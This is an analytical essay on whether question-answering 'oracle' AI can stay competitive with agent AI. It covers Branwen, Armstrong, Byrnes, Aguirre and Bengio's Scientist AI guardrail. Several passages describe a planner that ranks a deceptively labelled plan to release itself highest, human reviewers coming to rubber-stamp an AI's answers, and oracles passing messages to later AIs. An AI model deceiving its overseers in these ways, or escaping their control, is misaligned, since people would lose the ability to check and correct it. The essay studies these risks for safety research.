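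Branwen allowed that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worries about failures that hit every copy at once, such as hackers seizing a whole drone fleet, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he wrote that "the pressure will always be there". Sotala thought that the risk of a malfunction would hold back established companies, which have the most to lose, and that this would give startups a reason to go further. The economic argument therefore gives reason to expect a move towards agents, but not by any particular date. If the law kept people in charge of important decisions for twenty years, the argument could still be right, but an oracle might have served its purpose by then.

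Besides seeking profit, an owner might release an AI because they think it deserves freedom or believe, perhaps wrongly, that it is harmless. Someone who is dying or losing a war might prefer even a small chance of rescue to near-certain death. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), added criminals and terrorists to the list of people who might release one. It takes only one group, acting for any one of these reasons, to release a dangerous system. If twenty groups each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Better containment doesn't prevent this, because the owners release the system deliberately.

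### Does acting make an AI better at answering?

Branwen's second argument, the learning argument, is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, which the economic argument doesn't assume. An AI that chooses actions can also choose what to study, how long to think about it and which experiments to run, and good choices improve its predictions. The best agent should therefore beat the best tool even at answering questions, so anyone who insists on a tool would get a system that is less intelligent as well as slower.

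Choosing one's own data can help. Suppose an engineer has plenty of identical beams and wants to find the load at which they break, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. If she picks each load after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and find the answer to within a kilogram in ten tests. If she picks loads at random, she needs about 2,000 tests before the range is typically down to a kilogram. In the theoretical results that Branwen cites, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls similarly, from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

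Branwen found similar gains at every level of machine learning. Networks do better when they can concentrate on the relevant parts of an input, or compute for longer on hard cases. Programs can also choose training examples and design other networks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached. A program trained only on human games can fail badly against a move so poor that no human would play it, because its training games don't include the consequences of such a move.

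Most of these examples involve "actions" that stay inside the computer. Attention, which lets a network focus on part of its input, changes nothing in the outside world, and AlphaGo explored simulated boards. A boxed oracle could do both and still affect the world only through its answers. Karnofsky wanted a person to approve the program's plan, not each step of its calculation. The conflict arises only when the AI would learn best by searching the internet, questioning people or running physical experiments.

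The counterfactual oracle loses some of the benefit because its operators pick the graded questions at random, so it can't choose to get feedback on the questions that would teach it most.

Giving an AI even a little choice may capture much of the gain from making it an agent. Branwen mentions a result about queues: joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest waits compared with joining one at random, but a third or fourth option helps much less. This is only an analogy, but if AI works similarly, designers might get most of the advantage by allowing a few restricted choices, without building a nearly unrestricted agent.

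Branwen also offered a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. Let Π stand for the set of policies open to a system, and *V*(π) for how well a policy π performs. If the tool's policies are a subset of the agent's, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

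This is true of any larger set. But it compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. Branwen explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it operates long enough for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses.

These assumptions can fail. Suppose a tool earns its owner 100 a day, and the agent version tries ten extra actions for 20 days each, earning an average of 5 a day less while it experiments. Exploration costs the owner 1,000. If one of the actions then adds 2 a day, the owner breaks even after another 500 days. If none helps and the agent goes back to acting as a tool, the owner stays 1,000 behind. If one of the experiments does irreversible damage, the owner may never catch up.

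The proof also leaves out how people use tools. It compares an agent with a tool on its own, but the real alternative is a tool plus a person who acts on its advice. That pair can do many of the things an agent can do, only more slowly, so the economic argument becomes relevant again. Also, if the measure *V* leaves out some kind of harm, the policy with the highest score may be one that nobody would want.

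In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned whether intelligence comes from acting. He compared a language model to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it and has no destination of its own. Developers train such a model mainly to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. In the discussion below the post, Barak estimated that this stage used 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-4, and that the training which turned it into a chatbot or a trading agent was a thin layer on top. He argued that developers couldn't get through 3.6 trillion training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each one.

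The strength of Barak's point depends on how long each reward takes to arrive. At one second each, 3.6 trillion steps in a row would take about 114,000 years, but a million copies working in parallel would finish in six weeks. If each reward took a day, the million copies would need nearly 10,000 years. The point is therefore strong for subjects where results arrive slowly, but weak for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt almost at once. The 99.9% also reflected how companies trained models in 2023, which they could change.

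Barak did not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits as agents, and he expected people to build agents. A critic in the same discussion answered that pure predictors are very easy to turn into agents and that competition encourages people to do it. If Barak is right, this becomes even easier, because the owner of an excellent tool already has nearly everything an agent needs. Barak's reply therefore weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but strengthens the economic argument.

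Agency could also appear without anyone intending it. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives three reasons to expect systems that plan with a broad understanding of the world: such systems are useful, the available training methods may favour them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that other systems could do the same jobs. If usefulness does matter most, whether tools become agents depends mainly on what people want done.

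### The best plan may be to release the planner

On 4 July 2014 Stuart Armstrong, who had led the first long study of how to control oracles, posted a short argument under the title *Tools want to become agents*. It isn't about markets or training. It concerns what a planner would recommend if it worked as intended:

1. A tool looks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has.
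2. The best plans use those resources as effectively as possible.
3. One of the resources is the AI itself, which is better at getting things done than anything else the owner has.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This needn't be obvious from the plan, which might involve copying the AI's software to another machine, or getting people to keep consulting the AI and doing what it suggests. When a reader objected that a single-minded program would have no reason to be sneaky, Armstrong replied by comparing two versions of the same plan. If the plan has an honest label, people shut the project down once they realise what they are building, but if it has an attractive label, nobody objects until it is too late.

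Invented numbers show how ranking alone can produce deception. Suppose the plan works 90% of the time if nobody interferes. With the honest label, people stop it 80% of the time, so it succeeds 18% of the time. With the attractive label, they stop it 5% of the time, so it succeeds about 86% of the time. An ordinary plan that leaves the AI as a tool succeeds 60% of the time. Ranking by chance of success therefore puts the disguised plan first, the ordinary plan second and the honestly labeled plan last.

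Scoring a plan only by its results once people carry it out doesn't prevent this, although it kept the route planner from misleading people. People may take months to carry out a large plan and can stop halfway, so the program's description of the plan affects whether it succeeds even after they have agreed to it.

One reader of *Tools want to become agents* thought the argument was circular, since a system that could devise a plan to become an agent must already be one. Armstrong answered that the system could simply be ranking plans, with "use this software as an agent" at the top of the list. This seems right, since a chess program can rank a queen sacrifice first without wanting to lose its queen.

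Another objection was that people could give a tool a limited goal. If the goal is to make a million paperclips and then stop, an agent that keeps making them would not serve it. Armstrong pointed out that telling a program to suggest a plan and then stop limits how long the program runs, not the effects of the plan. Anyone who could write a truly limited goal would have solved the problem of low-impact AI and, he thought, most of that of Friendly AI. The reader replied that he set a limited goal every time he used Google Maps. A third participant answered that Google's engineers had already restricted the search to cars and roads, and that restricting a general planner's search safely is the hard part.

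The reader also argued that an AI with a human grasp of language would understand the limits that people leave unstated. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a later discussion, gave ChatGPT as an example. ChatGPT usually takes requests in their ordinary sense, and participants expected that a robot built on a similar model would fill a cauldron without flooding the room. This counts against the idea of a planner that takes every request literally, but it is evidence only about the systems that companies chose to build. One participant remarked that none of it would matter if somebody trained a powerful planner with a single simple goal.

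Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than his earlier one about AIs that aim for good-enough results. He told one critic that he could describe a toy case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, but that working out how far this applied to real systems would be a much longer project. The critic expected developers to build advanced tools by improving earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents. That makes a sudden surprise less likely, but it doesn't show at what point a tool would start to rank becoming an agent as its best plan.

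The argument assumes that the AI can write open-ended plans and that it scores them by their results in the real world. Armstrong's two later designs each remove one of these conditions. A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a plan because it only picks from a short list. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing from a plan that releases it. These designs suggest that Armstrong saw his own argument as a problem to design around rather than a reason to stop working on oracles.

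### When people approve everything

An oracle might also end up making the decisions while it is still boxed and supervised by humans. As it builds up a good record, checking its answers comes to seem like a waste of time and overruling it comes to seem risky, so people gradually approve whatever it says. It then has about as much power as an agent, even though nobody decided to give it that power.

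Sotala and Yampolskiy collected early warnings that people could come to follow a machine's advice as a matter of course. In 1992, two critics of APACHE, a program that advised doctors, suggested that acting on its recommendations might become routine, until it was in effect dictating clinical decisions. Another warning concerned robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust the robot, their decision to fire is already a formality, and arming the robot would only remove that step. Officials also have reason to defer because people who follow the approved procedure are rarely blamed when it goes wrong. Sotala later imagined a corporate adviser that had never made a mistake, so that no employee would risk their job by going against it.

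These are mostly predictions and thought experiments, but simple arithmetic makes them plausible. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad recommendations and wrongly rejects one good one in a hundred. If a tenth of the recommendations are bad, about 91% of the reviewer's rejections are correct. If the adviser improves until only one recommendation in a thousand is bad, then out of 100,000 recommendations the reviewer correctly rejects 90 and wrongly rejects 999. About eleven in twelve rejections are now wrong, even though the reviewer is just as careful as before.

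A manager who looks only at that record will tell the reviewer to stop interfering. But leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the checks are still worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a plan that could kill people, the benefit of checking would far outweigh the harm. So deferring to the oracle is often a mistake where oracles matter most, but the people who defer may not find out for years.

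The arithmetic overstates the reviewer's reliability, because it is based on errors staying equally easy to catch. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases. Anyone could choose correctly between those. But as Branwen notes, citing Armstrong, the summary of a plan might omit its main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. Branwen adds that the people OpenAI used to rate its models' answers were easily fooled by fluent but wrong text. Those raters judged answers for a living, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

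Deference is a serious problem for Karnofsky's tool because its main safeguard is the person reading the answer. It matters less for the two formal designs, whose safety doesn't depend on anyone spotting a bad answer.

### From "agents will come" to "oracles are useless"

Even if all these arguments are right, they show only that people will build agents and that some tools will become agents or gain similar power. To conclude that research on oracles is pointless, we must also assume that a safe design has to stay competitive with unsafe ones for as long as people use it.

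Later researchers divided this requirement in two. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes *training competitiveness*, whether developers could produce the system as easily as rival systems, from *performance competitiveness*, whether the finished system could do the jobs people want from advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a proposal to use powerful predictors safely, applies nearly the same two tests. An oracle that learns from one answer in a hundred has trouble with training competitiveness, and one that can only pick from a short list has trouble with performance competitiveness. The economic argument concerns only performance, while the learning argument concerns both.

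Without the competitiveness premise, the objection would count against all research on safe AI. One participant in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a LessWrong discussion, observed that anyone who knows how to build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. If that risk were enough to discredit research on oracles, it would discredit the rest too. Oracles are still more exposed to the objection than most proposals, because letting an oracle act usually makes it more useful to an honest owner, while removing an agent's good goals doesn't.

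Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted most of the economic argument but still recommended work on oracles. They expected many owners to turn oracles into agents, so they didn't consider oracles a complete solution. But they thought an oracle might be a useful step towards a safe agent, and listed Oracle AI and confinement among the most promising approaches for the medium term.

Sotala and Yampolskiy made a similarly limited case for confinement. The writers they surveyed mostly agreed that confinement would be useless against a true superintelligence but might gain some time with weaker systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for teams that built a general AI unexpectedly and had prepared no defences. They also worried that a team might install the software and assume that this was enough.

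Extra time is valuable only if somebody can use it. Suppose a laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals and needs a reliable way to control agents. An agent could find one in four months, but nobody would yet know whether to trust the agent. An oracle, with people checking each step, would take ten months. The oracle would be much less competitive, but it would still finish two months before anyone caught up. If the laboratory's lead were only six months, the oracle would finish too late, unless governments had agreed by then to stop anyone from building such an agent.

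## How did defenders of oracles answer?

Armstrong and O'Rourke present the two formal designs without mentioning the problem of competition, so they don't explain why an owner would take precautions that a rival didn't. They conclude that their precautions would suit anything from a weak predictor to a superintelligence, and that further research might help with AIs that do more than answer questions.

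Armstrong's posts don't answer the economic argument either. In *Tools versus agents* he granted that agents are more useful for complex work, then recommended oracles over tools without returning to the point. Under *Tools want to become agents*, a reader remarked that people automating a process naturally move from something that answers questions to a tool, and then to an agent. The reply was "Thanks, that's another good point!" Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea, and someone responded by asking what an agent is. In the comments on Armstrong's 2019 contest, one participant noted that a certain training method would be too slow to compete, then dropped the subject because competitiveness didn't matter to that discussion. The people working on oracle designs seem to have treated the economic argument as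 a separate problem.

Other defenders did reply to it, and the oldest reply predates the 2017 paper by six years.

### An oracle that only has to work once

If people used an oracle to help solve the problem of AI safety and then retired it, it would have to stay competitive only until the problem was solved.

Karnofsky held a version of this view in 2011. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he expected that in every field, including the study of intelligence, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. He therefore expected some team with much better tools to redo the Singularity Institute's safety work, and go far beyond it, before anyone built a general AI. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman at philosophy and could do nothing else. Another specialised AI might study social science and show that a theory of Friendly AI would hardly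 affect what AI developers did. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that something of this kind would make the institute's existing work unnecessary.

Tallinn agreed that this could happen but wanted a plausible account of how such a team would form. Most of the developers of specialised AI he had met knew little about safety, and those who knew more had often learned about it through the Singularity Institute. This is a good reply, because a tool that is excellent at philosophy will work on whatever its owner asks. Somebody has to care about the safety problem beforehand and understand it well enough to ask about it.

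The team also needs enough time. Karnofsky guessed that the first owner of a powerful planner would have at least a week's lead, and that a week would be plenty of time to get superweapons or some other decisive advantage. But if unaided researchers would need 20 years to learn how to build a safe agent, a team with a week's lead would have to work about 1,000 times as fast, including time spent checking the results. With a two-year lead, it would have to work ten times as fast. A week is enough only if the team uses it to stop everybody else, and then the outcome depends mostly on what sort of people are on the team.

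Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the argument again in 2019 in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, this time as a direct answer to Branwen. He proposed that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, its owners can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves, or ask it how to design a safe agent. A commenter objected that an oracle able to reason about technology nobody has invented yet would already be very advanced, so the hard part would be getting that far. The commenter also doubted that anyone knew how to build an oracle that wasn't secretly an agent. Byrnes replied that he was assuming a solution to the technical problem in order to rebut the claim that nobody should try to solve it because oracles can't compete.

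A harder question is whether people could trust the oracle's answer. In the 2012 comments on *Tools versus agents*, one commenter suggested a mathematical oracle. It would receive axioms and a statement, and try to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible. If it took *T* steps, its score would be 1/*T*. Its operators would reset it after each problem, and it would know nothing about the outside world that it could use to plan an escape. Another commenter thought it would become really useful only once it knew some physics, and dangerous once it knew enough about people. The first commenter replied that its main use would be to let researchers study a superintelligence safely before they built a Friendly AI.

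A simple program can check a formal proof, however clever the system that wrote it. So in principle the oracle could deliver a design for a safe AI together with a proof that the design meets its specification. But someone would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof, and that is a large part of the original problem. Karnofsky also doubted that any amount of checking would justify enough confidence in an AI that had modified itself beyond recognition. If he was right, the oracle's owners would have no good reason to switch on an agent it designed, even if the agent was safe.

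Using an oracle to find mistakes in a design is more promising. A person who could never have found a mistake may recognise it at once when the oracle points it out, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check. The oracle would then be useful for safety even if nobody could trust it to approve a finished design. One of the winning entries in Armstrong's contest used a low-bandwidth oracle this way.

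### A thousand dollars for good questions

The contest addressed a different part of the objection, the claim that an oracle restricted enough to be safe has little to offer. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered two prizes of $350, one for each oracle design, and promised to share another $300 among entries with interesting but flawed ideas. People could enter any number of times until the end of August 2019. After reading some of the entries, Armstrong asked entrants to specify how long each episode would last and how the oracle would get its score before the episode ended. Entrants generally could not use a second oracle on the same problem.

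In many entries, the oracle would forecast things that people were going to produce anyway. In one, a counterfactual oracle would predict the most popular posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, over some future period. If the operators erased the answer, they would wait for the real posts and use a language model to measure how similar the predicted ones were. In another, people would promise that, after an erasure, they would spend a week working out the most useful message they could have sent themselves at the start, and the oracle would predict that message. Other entrants wanted to know how a randomly chosen citizens' assembly would vote after months of discussion, or what an opponent would say in a debate.

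The entries for the low-bandwidth oracle mostly used it to choose among options. In one, it would choose a location in a piece of software and a type of bug, and experts would look there and reward it according to the bug's severity. In another, it would choose among companies that run prisons and be scored on how much harm their former prisoners went on to do. A third had it choose which neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster.

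Some of these lists allow many more answers than they appear to. An oracle that may name any combination of 100 neighbourhoods has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so each answer carries 100 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a message that designers might trust was five bits long. A list of neighbourhoods seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI, but the designers would have to argue that from the content of the answers, because the answers aren't short.

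Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries. Armstrong thought the best ideas for this design used the oracle to speed up difficult human work, by having it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

Dai and an entrant called William_S jointly won the low-bandwidth prize. Dai's oracle names a place, such as a basement or a browser history at given coordinates, where investigators can look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress. If they find enough evidence, they carry out a more intrusive search, and they reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime. William_S's oracle helps people criticise a plan for building a safe AI. They list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they pick another at random. They then spend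 the same amount of time on each, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful.

The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to the person who noticed that a future AI could pass messages back through overlapping forecasts. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, won $50 for a scheme that trains an oracle to match the answers of a person who can consult the oracle on smaller questions, and Paul Christiano won $50 for criticising that scheme.

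The winning ideas are more useful than critics of oracles might expect. Suppose a research group asks for a forecast of its next month's papers, spends a day reading them, and then asks for the following month's. One forecast in a hundred is erased, and the group has to do that month's research itself. Getting through 100 months of research would then take about 99 days of reading and one month of work, or 129 days in total, which is roughly 23 times as fast as working normally. A rival whose AI did the research directly could be faster still, but the group with the oracle would not be hopelessly behind.

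The figure assumes that the forecasts are as good as the real papers, which would require the oracle to predict the results of experiments that nobody had run. The oracle would receive only one grade in 100 months of forecast research, so it would have to learn almost everything from papers that already existed. The forecast also shows only what these particular people would have done, so it won't reveal a fatal flaw in their plan that they would have overlooked.

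Using an oracle to judge human work has a similar limit. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed having a low-bandwidth oracle pick the passage in a safety proposal that most deserved further study, and rewarding it according to how much progress the researchers thought they had made. The entrant pointed out that the oracle would maximise apparent insight, which may differ from real insight. The contest couldn't show how often this would matter, because nobody had such an oracle.

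A contest asked people to make a restricted oracle as useful as possible, and within a month one entry had unintentionally illustrated the economic argument by removing the human who would act on the oracle's answers. It had a counterfactual oracle predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then had a machine do it. The entrant called the result a superintelligent agent and said it could act faster than a similar entry that left the action to a person, because the oracle's output went directly to the machinery.

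### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler questioned the usual assumption that an oracle would compete against a single general agent that does everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that a large collection of services, each doing a limited job very well, could provide what people want from superintelligent AI.

*Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the report, uses Google Translate as an example. A superintelligent version might know hundreds of languages and handle puns that work in several at once, but it would still only translate. It would have no goal of taking over the world or even of becoming a better translator. Other services could write books, make films or invent things, and all of them could exist before anyone built a superintelligent agent. Drexler expected people to automate AI research in the same way, with many systems each doing part of the work,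 so that no single system would need to redesign itself.

Drexler's model is a good answer to the claim that only a general agent can be highly capable. Karnofsky had also expected many revolutionary specialised AIs to come before a general one. But a service isn't necessarily an oracle. A system that drives a taxi has a limited job, yet it acts without a person approving each turn. The model limits what each system is meant to achieve but leaves open whether anyone checks its decisions.

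Services are also easy to combine. Suppose a shop has one service that forecasts demand, another that negotiates with suppliers and a third that pays bills. Someone can write a short program that runs every morning, using the first service to decide what to stock, the second to buy it and the third to pay. The combined system pursues profit indefinitely, although none of its parts does. Tallinn had warned about a short program of this kind in 2011. As the services become better and more general, the person writing that program needs to know less.

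Drexler did not deny this. He later wrote that he expected that dangerous superintelligent agents could appear fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. He wanted people to consider other arrangements as well, in which powerful systems would be easier to understand and manage. If those systems came first, people could use them to defend themselves against the agents.

Tallinn objected in his correspondence that a team relying on specialised systems for defence would be vulnerable to attacks in any field where its systems were incompetent. A broad enough collection of services might leave few such gaps, but somebody would have to coordinate it, and a human coordinator would be too slow in a fast attack. So the services model weakens the learning argument much more than the economic one, because it gives reasons to expect a safer starting point but no reason to expect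 people to stay there.

### Stopping at the oracle by agreement

Byrnes accepted that an agent would usually outperform an oracle and thought this showed the need for rules. He argued that however good a safe design is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that doesn't. People must therefore agree to stop somewhere, and Byrnes thought they might as well stop at oracles, since by then they could already use AI to invent technology and to think more clearly about their decisions.

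Byrnes added that the agreement would be easier to keep at that stage. If companies ran safe agents everywhere, a rogue employee might only need to delete the code that made an agent ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though Byrnes admitted the barrier was probably not very high, and Tallinn would have said there was hardly any barrier.

Byrnes's other reason was that inspectors could check a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." A rule that allowed only agents with a sufficiently low impact would lead to endless arguments about what counts as low. Byrnes claimed only that his rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives, not that it would be easy to enforce everywhere and forever.

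The rule is clearer about a machine's output than about which machines it covers. Byrnes wanted to allow ordinary robots and other specialised systems to act, but wasn't sure where to draw the line. A commenter thought a company would probably improve its AI for years, profiting from each improvement, until an official told it that one more upgrade would make the system a general intelligence. The company would then have a strong incentive to insist that the system was still specialised, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes conceded that his comparison between two kinds of agreement would be irrelevant if neither was achievable. In 2022 he added a note to the post saying that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

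Another commenter suggested regulating computer chips. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and large collections of them use a lot of electricity, so governments could find out who had them. The commenter also warned that if research on algorithms continued while chips were scarce, anyone who later got enough chips could make a sudden leap in AI capability.

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who heads the Future of Life Institute, turned these ideas into a fuller proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes building tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system could have one or two of these properties, so a very capable oracle that left all action to people might be acceptable. Regulation would become stricter as a system came closer to having all three.

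Part of the enforcement would work through chips. Developers would have to account for the computation they used, and governments would limit training to 10²⁷ operations and running a system to 10²⁰ operations per second. A computer working at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first. Security features in the chips could help enforce the limits. But limiting computation restricts autonomy only indirectly, because an owner can run a small model in a loop as easily as a large one.

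Aguirre's proposal on legal liability deals with the economic argument more directly. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be liable for the harm those systems caused even if nobody had been careless, and a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible firm. Suppose an agent would earn a company $2 million a year more than a tool, but would have a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would prefer the tool.

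If the company is worth only $100 million, though, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss falls to $1 million, and the agent becomes the better choice again. Making several firms each liable for the whole sum helps, as long as at least one of them can pay it. Courts couldn't collect damages if the catastrophe destroyed them, so Aguirre also wanted limits that apply before anyone builds the system.

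Such an agreement would defeat the economic argument where governments enforced it, because firms don't gain from an advantage they aren't allowed to use. The argument would still apply to governments themselves, particularly their armed forces. Neither Byrnes nor the commenters on his post explained how to get rival states to accept the rule. Byrnes argued that they would have to accept some such rule eventually, which is a reason to want an agreement but not evidence that one is likely.

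### A predictor that guards agents

The most recent defence is a design for a predictor meant to be valuable to the people who build agents. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, described it with several colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI, and Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

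Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track their uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues wanted the system to understand the world without trying to change it or to please people. They repeated the temporary-use argument by proposing that researchers use it to speed up science, including AI safety research. They also proposed using it as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway.

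As a guardrail, the system estimates the chance that an action *a* would cause harm, given data *D*. It considers many theories *T* and weights each by how probable it is:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Suppose one theory has a 95% probability and implies a 0.1% risk, while another has a 5% probability and implies a 40% risk. The overall risk is about 2.1%, so a threshold of 1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

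This answers the part of the economic argument about slow human review. If an agent takes a second to choose an action and the guardrail takes another second to assess it, the agent works at half speed. That delay matters, but it is much shorter than a ten-minute wait for a person. A company might well accept it to avoid accidents, just as it pays for other kinds of security. The predictor doesn't have to replace the agent, so it doesn't matter that customers prefer agents to oracles.

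The answer is weaker against an owner who doesn't want a guardrail. The owner could repeatedly ask the predictor which action was most likely to achieve some goal, then take that action. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would be an agent. LawZero can restrict who uses its own models but not who uses a rival's copy of the method, so preventing this would again require rules like Aguirre's.

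Operators would also have to set the threshold carefully, because an agent may take many actions. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million independent actions just below the limit would carry a combined risk of about 63%. Operators would therefore need to limit the total risk as well. A strict limit would block more harmless actions, which would give companies a reason to relax it.

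The learning argument matters again here because a guardrail has to foresee the effects of the agent's plans. If AI learns to understand the world much better by acting in it, a predictor that never acts will gradually fall behind the agent and start to miss the dangers in its most sophisticated plans. If Barak was right that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict, the guardrail could keep up, and might even use the same underlying model as the agent.

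## When did the research slow, and what reasons were given?

In 2025, Bengio's team was still designing systems that only answer questions, so it isn't clear that research on oracles declined. Forum posts are one way to check, since much of the work never appeared in journals. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page listed 84 posts in early February 2026. Readers had filed 23 of them there because theorists also use the word "oracle" for an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The third column below excludes those 23.

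| Year | Posts listed | Posts on oracle AI | Of these, by Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2017 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
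| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026, to early February | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of posts peaked at 11 in 2019, then fell to four in 2020 and 2021 combined. It recovered to 25 from 2022 to 2025, more than the 20 posted in the eight years from 2011 to 2018.

Armstrong wrote 19 of the 34 posts up to the end of 2020, but he stopped for good after announcing the contest results in June of that year. The other 15 posts came from 14 people, of whom only Byrnes wrote two. Since Armstrong was the only persistent researcher on the topic on LessWrong, work there could go quiet just because he changed subject.

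The list is a rough guide. It omits *Tools want to become agents* and *Oracle paper*, in which Armstrong announced the formal designs, so the zero for 2017 is misleading. It counts one post from 2015 twice. It also counts every post equally, although Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* received 364 points from readers and each of the seven posts from 2025 received fewer than ten. Most of the posts from 2022 are more substantial than those from 2025, but they are about language models and other predictors, and few of them propose an oracle in Armstrong's sense.

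Academic papers were always rare. Besides the FHI study, Roman Yampolskiy published a paper on confining AI in 2012. Armstrong and O'Rorke published their designs in 2017. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, from the same year, considers programs that answer only mathematical questions, in the hope that making them reliable will help with more general oracles. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote a chapter in 2018 about the strategies of a hostile oracle whose owners can reset it. In September 2020 Häggström, Yampolskiy and Armstrong joined the economist James Miller to propose testing oracles in chess.

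Later papers came mostly from other people and still cite the early work. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 study for the point that isolating a misaligned oracle offers little guarantee of safety. Heitzig traces the idea of making an AI safe by letting it only answer questions back to Armstrong and O'Rorke. These citations show that people remember the early work, but they aren't evidence that anyone is continuing it.

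The decline was narrow. Work on securing an oracle that might be hostile, such as Armstrong's, nearly stopped in 2020, but work on AI that predicts or answers without acting was growing again by 2022.

### What each explanation would predict

If the argument that tools become agents ended Armstrong's kind of research, researchers who left the field should have mentioned customers, rivals or the pressure to automate, and output should have fallen after the argument was made. If the designs failed technically, they should have named a problem they couldn't solve. If neither happened, the quiet years should coincide with changes in staff, funding or methods, and researchers elsewhere may have studied similar questions under other names.

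The dates don't fit the first explanation well. Tallinn made the economic argument in 2011, before the FHI study appeared in print, and Branwen's essay came out in 2016. LessWrong's page lists 14 posts on oracle AI from the five years before the essay and 17 from the four years after it. The contest and the final versions of both formal designs also date from the later period.

Branwen's essay may have had a delayed effect. Byrnes wrote his defence in August 2019 as an answer to it, so he evidently thought the essay was still putting people off. But the effect would have taken four years to appear and would have coincided with the main researcher's change of subject, so the dates can't show which of the two mattered.

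The technical explanation fits the dates somewhat better. Armstrong's last three technical posts on the list appeared between 22 November and 5 December 2019, and all three describe how oracles could go wrong by receiving messages from a later AI or by cooperating with one another. He proposed remedies and did not say that he was unable to solve the problems. Still, it would be natural to move on after finding that each fix needed another.

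Neither test gives much evidence about people who never joined the field. An argument can shrink a field by discouraging newcomers, and people seldom publish their reasons for not starting a project.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

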